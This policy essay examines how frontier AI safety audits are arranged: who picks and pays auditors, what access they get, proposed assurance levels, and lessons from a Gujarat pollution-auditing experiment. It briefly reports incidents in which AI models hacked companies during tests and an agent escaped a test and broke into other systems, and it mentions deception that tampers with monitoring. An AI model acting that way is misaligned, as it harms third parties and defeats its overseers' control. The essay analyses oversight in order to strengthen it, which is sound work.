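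| Pool budgets and the method and result of each draw | Officials changing a lottery after seeing the scores |
| Each pause in access, with the project that benefited | Favoured projects jumping the queue |
| Owners of companies that receive time, including any government stake | Awards following money or political ties |

Publishing every refusal by name could embarrass applicants and reveal unfinished ideas. A programme could replace names with codes in the public data and let independent researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement match the real names to political donations, former employers and reviewers. Applicants would have to agree to this when they apply, as they already agree to have their awards listed.

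A researcher would have enough requests to detect serious favouritism in NAIRR awards. If NAIRR approves just under 60 percent of requests, 900 awards imply about 1,500 requests. If half of those came from applicants with useful connections, a researcher would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 7 percentage points between their success rate and that of other applicants. The same chance of detecting a 4-point gap, similar to the effect of Republican donations on tariff exemptions, would require about 4,700 requests. With review scores, a researcher would need fewer requests, because they could compare applicants whose proposals were about equally good.

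A fund that supports only a handful of startups makes too few awards for statistical analysis. The useful evidence is a written comparison, made at the time of the decision, between the winner and the strongest company the fund turned down. It should record how each company did on the published criteria and which officials took part in the decision. If a minister or investor was later found to have a tie to the winner, an auditor could check whether the reasons for the award applied equally well to the company that lost.

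## Who chooses AI auditors and what they may see

An AI company that agrees to a safety audit usually picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides what the auditor may see, whereas applicants for public computing time have no say in who reviews their proposals. The company's control matters most once a law or a regulator relies on the auditor's report.

Every audit depends on three decisions: who qualifies as an auditor, who assigns and pays the auditor, and how much the auditor may see. Both the audited company and the government can abuse any of them.

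Companies that help write the entry test for auditors can set it low enough for any obliging consultancy to pass, or demand certificates that small, critical groups cannot afford. A government can license only the auditors it likes, which is a realistic worry in the United States. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to review AI models because of their ideological leanings. Many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development.

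A company that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and an auditor who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient. If officials choose instead, a government could send a hostile auditor to a developer it is in dispute with, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic in 2026, or a lenient auditor to one it favours.

Access is the easiest of the three to restrict quietly. A company might show the auditor its safest public product but not a riskier model that only its staff use. Officials could also misuse access by demanding records they want for another purpose.

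Suppose ten firms are qualified to audit AI companies and two of them are lenient. A company that can identify the lenient firms can hire one of them every time. If a public body draws the auditor at random, the chance of a lenient one is 20 percent. But if a licensing official has refused to license six of the strict firms, the chance rises to 50 percent. Even a strict auditor will find little if the company chooses which records the auditor sees.

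### How companies arrange audits now

Most outside evaluators get only the access an ordinary customer has, according to the survey of current practice in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The few with more access work under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Some companies do not name their evaluators.

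Evaluators also get little time, rarely more than a few weeks and often only days. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A company that controls access to its models doesn't have to ask evaluators for leniency. An evaluator knows that it might lose access to the next model if it writes a harsh report, and the company can stop inviting evaluators altogether because participation is voluntary. Neither fact shows that any particular evaluator has softened a finding.

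Some arrangements are better. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's methods and evidence for a report on whether its models might commit sabotage. METR has also read an unredacted company safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. This safeguard places little burden on the company, which keeps its secrets while the public learns whether an outsider thinks the redactions hide anything important.

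The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, favours leaving these choices with companies. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes developers deciding when to involve outsiders, and how deeply, based on how useful they expect the results to be. If a model is far from any dangerous capability, outsiders may only need to check the company's own tests. If it is near a danger threshold, they might also use their own methods and try to break the safeguards. The Forum adds that internal teams know their systems best, that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that repeating every test would be expensive and might expose trade secrets.

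These are good reasons to vary the depth of an audit and schedule it sensibly, but much weaker reasons to let the company choose the auditor. Although the company knows best whether its model is close to a threshold, it also has the most to lose if an outsider reports that the model is close.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. At higher levels, auditors examine more of the company and accept less of what it says without checking it.

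| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, plus some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Part of the model's internal workings, safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample and sophisticated fraud |
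| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models in full, and any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections, with several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The costs are very uncertain. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it rated AAL-1 achievable immediately and projected that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. AAL-4 would be strong enough to verify a treaty between the United States and China.

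Each level supports a different claim. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a model can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might confirm that the company followed its own release procedure, after repeating some of the company's tests and interviewing the people who made the decision. If audit reports didn't state the level, a company could advertise an AAL-1 audit as if it were an AAL-2 audit.

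Higher levels also guard against honest auditors mistakenly judging a whole company by examining one part of it. A model that passed every test may become riskier when the company connects it to new tools or relaxes a filter. Strong protection for the public product is little use if a thief can copy the model from a poorly guarded research server.

The levels do not specify who decides which one applies. If the company decides, it can buy the cheapest audit that satisfies its customers. A published trigger, such as requiring AAL-2 for any model within three months of the state of the art, would remove that choice, though somebody would still have to judge what the state of the art is. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that perform such assessments and would gain from stricter requirements. However, the paper openly acknowledges how little a short assessment can establish.

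### Access under the EU Code

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest three access levels, which combine access to the model with information about it.

At AL1, evaluators have black-box access, so they can question the model and read its answers but cannot look inside. They get minimal information about how the company built it. At AL2, grey-box access lets them see some of the model's internals, and they get substantial information. At AL3, white-box access lets them examine all of the model and retrain it, and they get comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues believe these levels match three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the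 art" and "more innovative" processes. AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a significant jump in ability, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access, ranging from none before release to more than 20 working days. With more time, evaluators can design tests for a particular model and repeat those with surprising results. This can also protect the company, because a hurried evaluator may overestimate a danger as well as miss one.

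The two January proposals use the term "black-box access" differently. A model scores every possible next word before it picks one, and evaluators can learn a lot from those scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes them in the black-box access for AAL-1, whereas Charnock and colleagues class closely related data as grey-box. A company could therefore promise "black-box access" and, without lying, withhold something the evaluator expected. A contract or regulation would be harder to evade if it listed the data and tools the evaluator gets.

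### Security as a reason to refuse

Giving evaluators deeper access carries risks. An evaluator who sees a model's scores may be able to work out details of its design, and one who has a version that never refuses requests could misuse it. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts these risks into seven categories: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, manipulation, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after the work has ended. The report, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, drew on 39 experts and had support from Google. It gives an indicative severity for each risk under each of six types of access,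 from questioning a model to using its computing infrastructure. It also proposes technical, procedural and contractual protections, and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

This framework could make refusals easier to challenge. A company that now refuses access "for security reasons" would have to name the risk and explain why the matching protection was not enough. If it feared stolen logins, for instance, the evaluator could offer to work in the company's offices on a company computer. The framework covers only private evaluators and independent researchers, so it does not protect against officials who misuse what they see.

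In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The episode supports strict controls on outside testing, but it only weakly supports excluding outsiders, because OpenAI admitted the same month that an agent had escaped from one of its own tests and broken into other companies' systems.

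### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from Indian factories. In 1996 a court in the state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, whom the plant hired and paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants, most of them textile factories, to the new arrangement.

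The old system had many safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. One team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off any auditor who filed a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while collecting and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees ($800). At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

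Under the reform, the researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

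Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants that had stayed under the old system. The table, calculated from the study's estimates, compares what auditors reported with what the colleges found.

| System | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | According to rechecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hires and pays the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
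| Random assignment, central pay and rechecks | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just inside the limit, much as officials in other countries priced contracts just below a procurement threshold. For dust and soot from boilers, 73 percent of auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the rechecks. Under the reform, 39 percent of auditors' readings still fell in that range, compared with 14 percent of the rechecks, so some false reporting continued.

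The change came from the auditors' incentives rather than from better auditors. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more pollution under the new rules.

Plants under the reform also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Water pollution accounted for most of the drop, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants cut back most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

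The size of the pollution effect is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and when Duflo and colleagues capped such values, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from a research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, reports a 28 percent reduction for air and water pollutants together.

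Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the reform as a package, so they could not measure how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could secretly pay its randomly assigned auditor for a good report if nobody rechecked the auditor's work, and auditors known for leniency would still win business without random assignment. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy, since reported pollution at reformed plants jumped when the bonuses began, but other changes at the same time could have contributed to the jump.

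The state adopted much of the reform in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditor nor the regulator can choose who audits a plant. Plants pay a fixed price. 3ie, which funded the study, attributes the adoption partly to unusual local conditions. A court had ordered the audits, the regulator had helped run the experiment, and plants, auditors and officials all agreed that the old system did not work.

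### What would transfer to AI

The experiment is strong evidence that certifying auditors is not enough when the audited company hires and pays them, because every auditor in the study had a certificate, including those who invented readings. The experiment is weaker evidence about how well the same package would work for AI.

AI evaluators disagree about which tests to run and what counts as a dangerous result. A pollution reading, by contrast, has a unit and a legal limit, and two competent people with the same equipment should get similar numbers. AI companies also change their models often, so a second auditor might test a different version from the first. A company could solve this second problem by keeping a frozen copy of the version the first auditor examined.

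Random assignment also needs auditors who can do one another's work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Perhaps a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating frontier AI, at organisations that specialise in different dangers, such as deception or biological weapons. A random draw might assign an expert on deception to a company whose main risk is bioweapons. One solution is to choose a lead auditor at random, who then hires specialists from a published list.

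Truthful reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator acted on them. It had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. An AI company that faced no penalty for a bad audit might improve its reports without improving its safety.

Rechecking audits is probably the easiest part to copy. If reviewers recheck one audit in five and always catch a false one, the penalty must exceed $1.5 million to deter an auditor who would gain $300,000 by lying. Losing accreditation could easily cost the auditor that much.

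### Financial auditing and its overseer

After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that sets standards for the auditors of listed American companies, inspects their work and can punish them. The Act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea, and companies still pay their auditors.

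This system shows that outsiders can read very sensitive records for years without making them public, which answers part of the security objection. It has been less successful at making auditors independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that after the reform, auditors still had conflicts of interest and still tended to follow procedures while missing larger problems. No experiment like Gujarat's has isolated how much the board improved audits.

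The paper recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work (sometimes by having a second team repeat an audit) and withdraw accreditation from those who do poor work. Such a body would itself be an attractive target for capture. The proposed protections are several sources of funding, a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and a role for more than one government in appointing and removing board members. Sharing that role would prevent a single president from replacing the board with allies, but seats might stay empty if the governments disagreed.

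The paper also recommends that auditors avoid depending heavily on one client. Other professions often see a danger when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. That threshold would be hard to apply to frontier AI. An auditor that earned equal fees from the six companies that signed the White House Accord, and had no other clients, would get about 17 percent of its income from each.

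Changing who pays would deal with the problem more directly. If each of the six had one AAL-2 audit a year at $1 million, and reviewers repeated a fifth of the work at the same price, the total would be about $7.2 million a year. A levy could easily raise that from companies of this size. Insurers could pay instead, and would have their own reasons to want accurate reports, but according to the paper there is little evidence yet on which model works best.

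### The rules on offer

Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments, which Trump called "self-policing". It has no legal force, though he told reporters it was "morally binding".

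Under the Accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, outside auditors are to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company therefore decides what its controls should achieve and the auditor checks whether they do, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that weak controls work as designed.

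On 3 December, administration officials and the six companies set deadlines. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they need to check against. Companies also have only four weeks to find qualified people, which favours evaluators they already have a relationship with.

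The EU Code goes further by requiring signatories to obtain independent external evaluations. But the requirement applies only if a company can find qualified evaluators, so companies can use a shortage as an excuse to skip the evaluations. Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta had done by the start of 2026, and show that they comply with the AI Act in another way.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on what developers must publish and report. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that existing laws generally require companies to have safety policies but set few standards for what those policies must achieve. It suggests adding mandatory audits to these laws, using their existing thresholds.

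In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most capable models to submit to review by "independent verification organizations", Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A new under secretary of commerce could license these organisations, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and the commerce secretary could restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The original package would have replaced state laws on frontier safety. By December, the revised bill no longer overrode stronger state laws, the news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

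| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company | The company | The company, since nothing in the Accord is binding |
| EU Code | The company, from the independent evaluators it can find | Usually the company or a charitable funder | A company can decline to sign, and a signatory can go without if it finds nobody qualified |
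| California and New York laws | The company, if it wants an audit | Usually the company or a charitable funder | The company |
| FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | Commerce decides who gets a licence, but licensing alone does not settle who assigns them | Licensing alone does not settle this | Commerce can refuse an auditor a licence, but a covered company cannot refuse review |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Software, at random | The plant, at a fixed price | Plants must submit an audit and cannot choose the auditor |

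None of the American or European arrangements stops a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. The FRONTIER Act would limit the choice to licensed organisations, but a company that could choose freely among them would look for the most lenient one.

Auditors may also turn down the riskiest models for fear of a lawsuit, since they usually have far less money than the companies they examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow published standards. If the protection were too broad, neither the company nor the auditor would be liable when an approved model caused harm.

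### The dispute over licensing

A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October 2026. The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

Licensing would keep out auditors who know nothing about AI or will approve anything for a fee. Without it, a company could set up a friendly consultancy and call it independent. Anthropic would benefit from being free to choose its own auditor, so its preference for that freedom deserves some suspicion. But it also had reason to fear official discretion, since the government had forced its models offline in June and officials had shaped OpenAI's list of early customers two weeks later. A commerce secretary who could withhold licences from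 evaluators whose views they disliked would indirectly control every audit.

A regulator run partly by industry is another possibility. Lau and colleagues cite reports that the administration was considering a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. Such a regulator might reduce a president's influence over licences, but it would give more influence to the companies the auditors examine.

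### Open accreditation or case-by-case approval

Open accreditation allows anyone who passes a published test to work as an auditor, while case-by-case approval requires an official or a company to decide whether a particular auditor is suitable for a particular job.

The shortage of auditors is a reason to let officials use their judgment, because a test written too early might reward the wrong things. Large accounting firms could collect certificates quickly, while a five-person group unusually good at finding flaws might fail because it has no quality-control manual. But the shortage also makes discretion more dangerous. If only five organisations can do the work, an official who rejects two of them removes 40 percent of the supply.

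A practical exam would suit small groups better than a list of certificates. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An accrediting body could do the same by planting flaws in a test model and its paperwork, and publishing how many candidates must find to pass. Tiered accreditation would also help. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a basic qualification with additional ones for specialities such as biosecurity, and proposes letting people without accreditation do limited technical work under a lead auditor.

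Independence is harder to test. Published rules can bar a lead auditor from owning shares in the company and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing the company and working for it. The rules should not exclude people for their opinions, although officials are right that someone who wants AI development to slow down may not be neutral about a new model. Disclosure, random assignment and rechecks address both that bias and the opposite bias of auditors who hope for a job at the company.

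Security requires some individual judgment, because no checklist can establish that a particular person is safe to trust with a model's weights, and a mistake could be irreversible. But a public body can make that judgment before anyone knows which company the auditor will examine. It could vet all the accredited firms for the deepest level of access, then draw one at random for each audit. The company would not have vetted its own auditor, and only the chosen firm would see the company's secrets. An auditor who failed the vetting could still do AAL-1 work, which needs much less access.

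This kind of vetting gives officials a way to exclude critics, so a refused auditor should get written reasons and an appeal to someone outside the department. Recognising accreditation from several governments would also protect auditors, because no single government could exclude them. But it would tempt weak auditors to apply wherever the test was easiest, so the governments would have to agree on a minimum standard first.

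Companies would keep the right to object to a particular auditor or request, for example because the auditor also advises a competitor. An independent arbitrator could settle such objections within days. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that if a company still withholds something without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may when a client withholds records. The published summary should also list what the auditor asked for and did not get.
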